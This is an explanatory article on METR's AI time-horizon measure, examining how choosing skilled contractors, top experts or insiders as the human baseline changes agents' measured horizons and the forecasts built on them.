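# Choice of human baseline in AI time horizons: top experts, skilled professionals and ordinary workers

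## What a time horizon measures and where human times enter

A time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human work. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, reads the output and continues until it submits an answer. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for its o3.

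Measured time horizons have risen a lot since then. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and since May it has marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported another round of measurements. That round adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

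Time horizons are appealing partly because they are expressed in hours of human work. Most benchmark scores mean little to an outsider, but everybody has some idea of what an afternoon's work is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is harder to interpret because it pools many benchmarks into a single score without tying it to any human scale. But people differ a great deal in how fast they work, so a time horizon depends on whose hours are used.

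### From tasks to human times

The measurement starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions, usually some starting files, and a rule for scoring the result. The shortest tasks in METR's first suite take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. That suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228.

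Next, people called baseliners make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. The result is the task's human time.

Suppose four baseliners finish a task in 1, 3, 3 and 9 hours. The product is 81, its fourth root is 3, and so the human time is 3 hours. The ordinary average would be 4 hours, because the one slow person pulls it up. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and because it predicts the agents' success better than the ordinary average does. (For log-normal times the geometric mean and the median coincide, so METR's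 figure is close to the time of the middle person among those who succeed.)

Some tasks have no usable timings, so an expert estimates how long they take. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have estimated times.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task, down from about eight originally, because the same agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is the target that the baseliners were aiming at, so human performance enters here too, though less visibly. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems within the suite, human performance enters only through the pass mark. METR fixes the length of all seven at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A stronger group of baseliners would raise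 the pass mark on these problems without changing their length.

### The success curve

There is now a human time for every task and a record of the agent's passes and failures. Longer tasks defeat agents more often, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, fitted separately for each agent:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log2(t)

Here t is the human time for a task in minutes, p is the agent's probability of completing a task of that length, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The values of a and b come from the fit. Because log2(1) is zero, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. Because log2(t) rises by one each time the task length doubles, b, which is positive, is the amount by which the log-odds fall with each doubling. In the fit, METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

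At p = 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = b log2(t) and the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power a/b. At p = 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is shorter.

A hypothetical agent with a = 4.74 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of about 240 minutes, or four hours. Its predicted success rate is 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

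The curve only approximates the data. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible shape and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises more or less steadily with the logarithm of human time. An agent therefore moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

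The method borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates a question's difficulty from the test-takers' own results. METR instead sets a task's difficulty independently of the agents' results, as the logarithm of human time, so the time horizon is expressed in minutes. The choice of people therefore matters, because their times set the scale on which every agent is measured.

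### Not how long an agent works alone

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its measurements, states that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours, although many readers take it that way. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that completes a task that takes a person two hours gets credit for a two-hour task, whether it worked for twenty minutes or all night.

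Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, described the horizon in a January 2026 post for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

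An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, not the length of the longest task it can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the looser "longest task" definition near the top and the correct one under its methodology. Agents complete some tasks well beyond their horizon and fail at others well short of it. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

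### Skill, context, motivation and the choice of average

"The time a person needs" leaves several things open, and arguments over the human baseline tend to run them together.

The obvious difference between programmers is general skill. Some are much better than others at programming of any kind. METR recruits skilled professionals, and Kwa concedes in his post that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster.

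Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use on a task, but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. Their example is the maintainer of a software package who has to fix a bug. She remembers earlier bugs in the package and can guess at the cause, she knows where in the code to look, and she knows whether her organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. A middling engineer who has looked after the package for five years may well work faster on it than a brilliant engineer who has just joined the firm and has more skill but none of this context.

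Kwa and colleagues note that METR's baseliners know less about the work than an ordinary employee would, which lengthens the human times, but are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. These effects do not necessarily cancel out. The researchers designed most of the tasks to need little context, so missing context should lengthen the times less than it would on tasks taken directly from a company's backlog.

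Motivation also affects human times, since the same person works at different speeds for a bonus, an hourly wage or nothing. METR paid its contractors extra for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times, whereas an employee doing a similar job usually isn't timed. Incentives also affect whether people finish, and therefore which attempts are included in the average.

Finally, several people's times must be combined into one, and this statistical choice can be mistaken for a choice of which people to measure. In the example above, the same four baseliners give a human time of 4 hours by the ordinary average, 3 by the median or the geometric mean, and 1 hour if only the fastest counts. Taking the fastest of several professionals is an easy way to imitate an expert baseline, but the fastest of ten people will tend to beat the fastest of three from the same pool, so a task's length would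 depend on how many people attempted it. The choice between averages matters less in practice. Kwa estimates that the ordinary average would have raised METR's human times by about 25%.

### What a different baseline does to the figure

Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take skilled professionals 4 hours, which gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours. Now suppose that insiders, people who already know the codebase, do every task in the suite five times faster. The 4-hour tasks then count as 48-minute tasks, so the same agent runs give a horizon of 48 minutes on insider times.

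The formula gives the same answer. Write s for the insider time of a task, so that t = 5s, and put 5s in place of t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (a − b log2(5)) − b log2(s)

Dividing every human time by five leaves the steepness b unchanged and lowers the level a by b log2(5). For the invented agent, a falls from 4.74 to 3.35, the 50% horizon from 240 minutes to 48, and the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to just under 10. In general, dividing all human times by a constant divides the horizon by that constant. This holds for any curve, logistic or not, because the division changes only the labels on the time axis. The rule does require the ratio between the two sets of human times to be the same on every task. If insiders save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, no single divisor converts one horizon into the other.

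Factors of this size are large compared with the uncertainty METR reports. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR obtains such intervals by resampling the tasks and the runs, so they reflect variation in task selection and agent performance but not the choice of people METR timed. A baseline population five times faster would have put the same model at 64 minutes, far below the bottom of the interval. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread among METR's own baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

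So "four hours" and "48 minutes" can both be correct for one agent, but a reader who has the wrong people in mind will misjudge it. A manager who takes "four hours" to mean half a day of her own team's work will overrate the agent fivefold if her team are insiders like those in the example. METR warns against a similar mistake when it compares its baseliners to a new hire or a freelance contractor and adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

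Human times can come from three main groups. A skilled-professional baseline, which is METR's choice, uses times from qualified people who have not seen the task or its codebase before. A top-expert or insider baseline uses times from the fastest people in the field or from people who already know the project, and these shorter times lower the horizon. An ordinary-worker baseline uses times from people who do such tasks in their jobs and were not selected for excellence. Whether this raises or lowers the horizon depends on how far their familiarity with the work makes up for their lower skill.

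## The case for timing skilled professionals new to the task

METR prefers timing skilled newcomers to timing top experts or insiders because it wants a fair comparison for the agents and needs to repeat the measurements as models improve.

### Whom METR hired and how it paid them

Of the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The rest are 66 one-step tasks that take less than a minute and the seven RE-Bench problems.

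METR recruited 140 engineers for the whole HCAST collection, including tasks that the first suite left out. They made 563 attempts, about four each. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer, cites these figures from the HCAST paper. The recruits typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Kwa and colleagues put the average at about five years of relevant experience and report that the software engineers had more than the machine-learning and security specialists.

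Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest baseliner also received their full hourly rate times that average.

An engineer might be paid $80 an hour for a task that takes baseliners five hours on average. If she finishes first, in three hours, she earns $240 in wages, $200 for succeeding and $400 for speed, or $840 in total. A colleague on the same rate who succeeds in ten hours earns $800 in wages and $200 for succeeding, or $1,000 in total. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slowness, and the slower engineer does earn more for this task. But the faster one earns $280 an hour, compared with the slower one's $100, and has seven more hours for other work. METR's contractors did have other tasks to move on to, so the scheme probably favoured speed overall.

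The HCAST baseliners worked in Vivaria, the software platform METR also used to run its agents. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

For RE-Bench, METR drew on the same pool of people and offered the same incentives, but gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than asking them to reach a target score as fast as possible. Baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have made the human scores too high. METR sets the pass mark at the average human score, so on these seven problems agents are measured against professionals who may have had AI help.

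METR timed its own employees on the one-step tasks. Its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds, so it built a web application that stops the clock when the person chooses an answer. Employees made three or four attempts at each task in total.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The 249 attempts on one-step tasks account for almost none of that time. The other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench, averaged about four and a half hours each. An appendix gives about 460 attempts for HCAST, so the rest may be the RE-Bench attempts. According to the paper, the human times come from actual attempts for 148 of the 169 tasks and from researchers' estimates for the other 21, all in HCAST.

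### Why METR prefers newcomers

An agent begins a task with the instructions, the starting files and what it learned in training, but without the context a team member would have from meetings and earlier work on the same bug. A contractor seeing the files for the first time is in much the same position. METR says on its measurements page that it designs tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both, and that it generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents.

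If METR timed the code's maintainer instead, an agent that failed a task the maintainer finishes in twenty minutes might lack ability, or it might lack a fact that the maintainer remembers and nobody wrote down. The time horizon would not separate these two causes. A newcomer lacks most of the same information as the agent. There is also some evidence that newcomers' times predict agents' results better. In a small trial on METR's own code, the agents' success roughly fitted the times of outside contractors but fitted the maintainers' times badly.

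Agents and newcomers get the same information about a task but bring different knowledge to it. METR staff watched and annotated recordings of 50 human attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). A language model already knows most such things. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute task" may therefore contain only five minutes of actual work, and someone who had done a similar task the day before would be much quicker.

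On very long tasks, the same feature becomes an argument for METR's choice. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work (167 hours) as the milestone for their forecasts, partly because new employees finish settling in around then and begin to produce value. An agent with a one-month horizon could perhaps learn a codebase as a new employee does, and then do work that requires that knowledge. On this view, the insider's advantage comes from a finite amount of earlier work, which a sufficiently capable agent could also do. Insider times would leave that work out.

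The milestone has a precedent in a 2023 proposal by Richard Ngo. As Kwa and colleagues summarise it, a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for the task. That comparison also uses competent people in general rather than record-holders.

Evaluators can also hire more contractors than insiders. METR used one pool of contractors for both HCAST and RE-Bench. If a contractor leaves, another with similar experience can take over without much change in what the human times mean. Insiders are harder to replace because a maintainer knows one codebase. The next project needs a different maintainer, who may have worked on it for six months or for ten years, so familiarity would vary from project to project in an insider baseline.

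Even contractors are expensive. At HCAST's hourly rates, 2,529 hours would cost about $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa recalls that building tasks and timing people were both very expensive, and that the team did the minimum work needed to get a sufficiently robust result.

### Consistency before exactness

Kwa defends the baseline mainly by arguing that consistency matters more than its exact level. He accepts that several choices were judgement calls, including how skilled the baseliners should be, and estimates that different conventions could change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, but he thinks METR's choices were reasonable. He cared most about how fast horizons grow and when they would reach one month, rather than the exact horizon of any one model.

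Kwa and colleagues show why with a worked example. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is about eight doublings longer, so at one doubling every 218 days it would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. If the human times are all twice as long as they should be, o1's true horizon is half as long, and the extra doubling needed delays the date by 0.6 years. If instead the doubling time is twice METR's estimate, that delays the date by 4.8 years.

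By the same arithmetic, if every human time were five times too long, the forecast would need another 2.3 doublings, which take about 1.4 years. That is a lot for anyone planning next year's budget, but small compared with the forecast's other uncertainties. The level also depends heavily on the subject, which supports Kwa's priorities. He notes that horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's software tasks, so no single figure in hours could describe an agent's ability at everything.

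The defence holds only if METR's human times are off by the same factor on every task. Yet METR timed employees on tasks of a few seconds and contractors on tasks of minutes or hours, and most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa thinks the effect on the doubling time would be modest, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

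Consistency is also little help to someone who needs to know the level of the time horizon. A company deciding whether to give a four-hour job to an agent wants to know whose working time METR is measuring. Kwa admits that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and METR says on its measurements page that its human times probably overstate what an expert needs, because professionals who do equivalent work in their daily jobs know much more about it beforehand.

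The word "expert" makes these concessions easy to miss. METR's page defines the horizon by "human expert completion time", but the experts are the contractors described above. They know their field and have about five years of experience, but no knowledge of the project. Readers may instead picture a leading researcher or the person who designed the system, who would be much faster.

Kwa's "more than 1.25" is also only a lower bound. In the same small trial on METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. For people who compare an agent with their own experienced staff, the choice of baseline could therefore matter far more than Kwa's figure implies.

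### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin argues that METR based its human times on too few people and recruited them in the wrong way. He calculates that each HCAST task had around three successful attempts, many by the same people, and says that nearly all the baseliners came from one social network. He writes that one cannot generalise from such a group to all software engineers, let alone to all humans, and calls the procedure "unscientific in the extreme".

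His count of three successes per task is slightly low because he divides the 286 successful attempts by all 97 HCAST tasks, including 21 whose times were estimated. The tasks with measured times average nearly four successes each, which is still very few.

The later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler put the spread between METR's baseliners at a factor of about 2.3. With four independent people, the uncertainty in a task's human time falls to roughly the square root of that factor, or 1.5 in either direction. A nominal four-hour task could then easily have a true time of 2.7 or 6 hours, so METR's human time for any single task is not very reliable.

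But a horizon depends on a curve through well over a hundred tasks, so chance errors in different directions partly cancel. Kwa and colleagues checked this by multiplying the length of every task by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseline times. They did this 10,000 times to see how far the forecast date of a one-month horizon would move. In his January note, a general reply to critics, Kwa reports that this noise had minimal impact on the results. ErnestScribbler's results are more mixed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models were less robust, and their confidence intervals widened by 14% once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the human times.

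Those checks address the sample's small size but not how METR recruited it, because whatever the baseliners have in common affects every task in the same direction. Suppose that people who know METR's employees work 1.5 times as fast as other engineers with similar qualifications. Then every human time is too short for the wider group by that factor, and an agent with a reported four-hour horizon has a six-hour horizon on the wider group's times. Hiring forty people per task from the same network would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error, and adding random noise separately to each task would not reveal it.

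Witkin's objection is therefore a good one about the level of the time horizons, though nobody has shown the direction of the bias. People with links to an AI research group might be faster than other professionals, or they might just be more willing to take on odd contract work. METR could find out by recruiting a second group through an ordinary freelance marketplace and timing both groups on the same few dozen tasks.

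His criticism that METR fails to represent all software engineers is weaker. METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals, and timing a random sample of the whole profession would have measured something else. Still, METR's wording leaves some room for the broader reading. The abstract of the 2025 paper defines the horizon by "the time humans typically take" and specifies only in the next sentence that the people timed had relevant expertise.

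Kwa does not claim that the time horizon estimates themselves are precise. When METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He puts more weight on the trend, which would not be affected by a bias shared by all the human times.

### Longer tasks and fewer measured times

By January 2026 the suite was running short of tasks that the best agents could not do. That month METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15. All the additions came from HCAST, a collection for which METR had already recruited baseliners. METR also revised 53 existing tasks and gave 26 of them new human times.

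| | First suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | about 196 days | about 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new version reuses the first suite's results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which helps to explain why the longest trend barely changed, but the horizons of individual models changed a lot. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Horizon estimates can evidently shift between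 versions even when the baseliners are the same kind of people.

The human and AI test conditions also became less alike at the same time, because METR moved its agents to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The HCAST baseliners whom Kwa and colleagues describe had worked in Vivaria. The change seems to matter little. When METR ran the old tasks on both platforms, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on Vivaria and 270 on Inspect, a small difference compared with the confidence intervals.

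The January figures also need a later correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in how the curve was fitted. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. The correction is unrelated to the baseliners, but it is about as large as some of the baseliner effects that people argue over.

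The number of tasks of eight hours or more doubled, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Timing skilled newcomers therefore describes most of the suite well but not its longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and gives this as a reason to build longer ones.

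Timing people on much longer tasks would soon become impractical. If four newcomers each spent 160 hours on one task, their 640 hours would equal a quarter of all the human time behind the 2025 paper. Paying them at HCAST's rates would cost between $32,000 and $64,000 before bonuses, and some of them might fail the task. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between measuring many short tasks and very few long ones.

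The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues goes further in this direction with much longer tasks, and it covers difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that task length on the earlier plot had doubled every four months and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The four-month figure is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated for models since 2023.

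Some of the November tasks use a different human standard. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The design task depends on the judgement of people who build evaluations for a living, and a newcomer's working time could not replace that judgement.

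## The case for timing top experts and insiders

Forecasters are often particularly interested in the researchers and engineers at AI companies. If agents could do their jobs, those companies could develop new models with far less human labour, and AI progress might speed up. These people are unusually skilled and know their employer's code. Advocates of a faster human baseline want task lengths to reflect how long such people take.

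### Whose labour an agent would replace

Suppose a change to a company's training software takes an outside contractor eight hours and the company's own engineer 90 minutes. METR's method counts this as an eight-hour task. But an agent that completes it saves the company only 90 minutes of its engineer's time.

After METR's small trial on its own code, Kwa and colleagues interpreted time horizons as a comparison with people who lack context. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* concludes that METR is therefore measuring the wrong thing, because most software development relies on context that developers have built up over time. It argues that researchers who want to predict when agents will take over coding jobs should compare them with insiders who have that context.

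This criticism is too harsh on METR's measurements, since a scale based on how long newcomers take can still rank agents and track their growth. But it is fair to anyone who bases a forecast about jobs directly on that scale.

Another reason to time experts is that most professionals may never finish very hard tasks, so METR's human times for those tasks come from whoever was good enough to succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that, as he understands it, METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled baseliners. If so, an hour at the long end of the scale represents more skilled work than an hour at the short end. Using top experts for every task would remove this inconsistency. Kokotajlo guesses that the problem makes little practical difference, but he wants benchmark builders to publish their baseliners'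 skill levels along with their times.

Top experts and insiders are not always the same people. A top security researcher has no special knowledge of a hospital's billing software, and the person who maintains it may be an average programmer. Senior engineers at AI companies are usually both, so forecasts about AI research tend to make a single adjustment for skill and context together.

### How the AI Futures Project adjusts for faster engineers

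*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the estimate of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

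Eli Lifland estimated the 80% time horizon that this would require under two baselines. His median was six months of working time for real work tasks "as baselined by the best humans with strong incentives", and ten years for an extended version of METR's task suite with METR's existing kind of baseliners. He kept METR's scale and raised the required horizon, which has the same effect on a forecast as shortening the human times and leaving the required horizon unchanged.

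Who is timed accounts for only part of this twentyfold difference. Lifland also thinks that METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, above all poor feedback on whether the work is going well. He notes that METR's baseliners are competent but not the best, are not always experts in the task's field, and have little context. He cites the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, but expects familiarity to matter less on long tasks, because newcomers have time to gain it. In the other direction, some of METR's scoring rules are stricter than real work would be. He does not divide the factor of 20 among these considerations, so the forecast contains no separate estimate of how much faster an AI company's engineers are.

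Adjusting by a factor of 20 shifts the forecast date by about 19 months. That is the time needed for about 4.3 doublings at the forecast's median doubling time of 4.5 months, if that rate stays constant. The shift is much smaller than the uncertainty in Lifland's ten-year figure, which has an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans nearly 14 doublings, which would take about five years at the same rate.

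Lifland thought an agent might need to score 1,200 years on METR's scale before it could handle real projects of a few months. No engineer plans a 1,200-year project, but AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that he chose such a high figure because he was unsure how well METR's experiments represent real work.

Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author, put the required horizon on METR's scale at only six weeks. He pointed out that METR's baseliners would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so agents that reached that level might beat people at many coding tasks. Lifland's requirement is 80 times longer, although both men had the same data about METR's baseliners.

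The group's later estimates are no easier to break down. Its newer milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered his median requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that change brings the milestone forward by about six months. He gave no new evidence about the speed of METR's baseliners.

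By August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Its forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. This measure doesn't require choosing baseliners, because it compares the engineers with themselves. But the evidence for current uplift is weak, and comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up.

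The AI 2027 team deserves credit for making an adjustment. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, criticises the team's forecasts as far too optimistic about real-world work, but acknowledges that the team expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones. He mentions estimates that experts in a field may be up to ten times as fast as generally skilled programmers.

### Cybench and the first team to finish

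Cybench shows how an evaluator can get experts' times without hiring experts. Stanford researchers released this set of 40 problems in 2024. The problems come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The human time for each problem is how long the first team took to solve it in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. In the first tests, agents working without hints solved only problems that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less.

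Competitions are a useful source of human times because the contestants want to win and the organisers have already recorded when each team finished. In security, the winner's time also matters in practice. A company with a vulnerable server needs to know how soon the first attacker could get in, more than how long a typical attacker would take.

But a first-solve time can understate or overstate the labour a problem took. Five teammates who work together for an hour put in five hours of labour, but the log records one. If the clock starts when the organisers release a problem, the recorded time also includes any hours the winning team spent sleeping or working on something else. Both errors vary from problem to problem, so no single correction turns first-solve times into hours of individual work.

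### The fastest time depends on how many people try

A more general objection to any baseline that uses the fastest time is that this time tends to be shorter when more people are timed. The size of the effect can be calculated.

Suppose the times of everyone who finishes a task are log-normal, with a one-standard-deviation spread of a factor of 2.3, which is the spread ErnestScribbler found among METR's baseliners. Someone one standard deviation faster than the middle person then takes 1/2.3 of the middle person's time, and someone two standard deviations faster takes 1/2.3². If the fastest of n people is on average z standard deviations ahead of the middle, the fastest person's typical time is:

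middle person's time ÷ 2.3^z

The value of z comes from the bell curve and rises with n. For four people it is 1.03, so the fastest is typically 2.3^1.03, or about 2.4, times faster than the middle person. The last column below shows what an agent's four-hour horizon becomes if the fastest person's time replaces the middle person's on every task.

| People who finish | z | Fastest compared with middle person | Four-hour horizon becomes |
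|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.4 times faster | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 times faster | 51 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 times faster | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15 times faster | 16 minutes |

If two competitions used the same problem and had equally skilled contestants, but one had 20 finishers and the other had 1,000, the larger one would typically make the problem look about a third as long. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of three is more than six months of AI progress. This distortion can affect sets of problems drawn from competitions of different sizes, such as Cybench.

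The spread of 2.3 includes luck as well as lasting differences in skill, so the best programmer in 1,000 is not always 15 times faster than the middle one. The winner of a particular race may have tried the right idea first, and would probably win by less on the next problem. The calculation also relies on the far end of the bell curve, which METR's samples of about four people per task are too small to test. For a task that takes the middle person 30 minutes, the formula predicts a winning time of 2 minutes, which may be too short even to read the instructions.

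Defenders of an expert baseline can avoid most of this by replacing the fastest time with another measure, such as a fixed percentile. Under the same assumptions, someone on the edge of the fastest tenth is 2.9 times faster than the median person, however many people take part. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without systematically shortening it. But an evaluator would need far more than four people per task to measure that percentile directly.

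The other option is to choose the experts before timing begins. An AI company could ask the same five senior engineers to attempt every task and take the geometric mean of their times, as METR does with contractors. Adding a sixth engineer would not systematically lower the mean. The objection therefore applies to using record times, but not to timing experts in general.

### What a record costs

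METR has also used record-setters as a baseline, though it measured their work in dollars. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement on a problem (METR, 2026). Agents have tended to make quick, cheap gains and then level off, while people keep improving as they spend more. The agent therefore achieves more than people for the same money below the expenditure horizon, and less above it.

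METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants have set 82 records since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note, METR (2026) had pointed out that long-running contests give a rough idea of how much human effort their progress took. The speedrun also fits the argument that only the best people make headway on very hard problems, since ten of its 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up.

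The evidence for the human side of the comparison is thin. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors estimated that each record took between 5 and 40 hours, or about 140 hours in total for a combined improvement of 9.8%, which is roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. It estimated 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own. Scaling its estimates up to match theirs gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

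METR then let agents built on six models work from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of a contributor's work at $150 an hour.

Comparing costs helps when people differ in speed. An expert who works three times as fast as a colleague and earns three times as much costs the same per task, so it no longer matters which of them is the baseline. Comparing costs also limits the agent's resources, which the ordinary time horizon leaves vague. In a companion note, METR (2026) calls money the more natural unit when human and agent spending appear on the same axis. But pay is rarely proportional to speed. METR applied a rate of $150 an hour to people who set records, although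 this corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which it describes as reasonable for a junior AI researcher starting out. At twice the wage, a 1% improvement would cost about $5,000.

The result is very sensitive to such changes. METR recalculated the expenditure horizons for three assumptions about human cost. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% improvement gives the speed-up at which the agent and people break even.

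| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12% speed-up) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |
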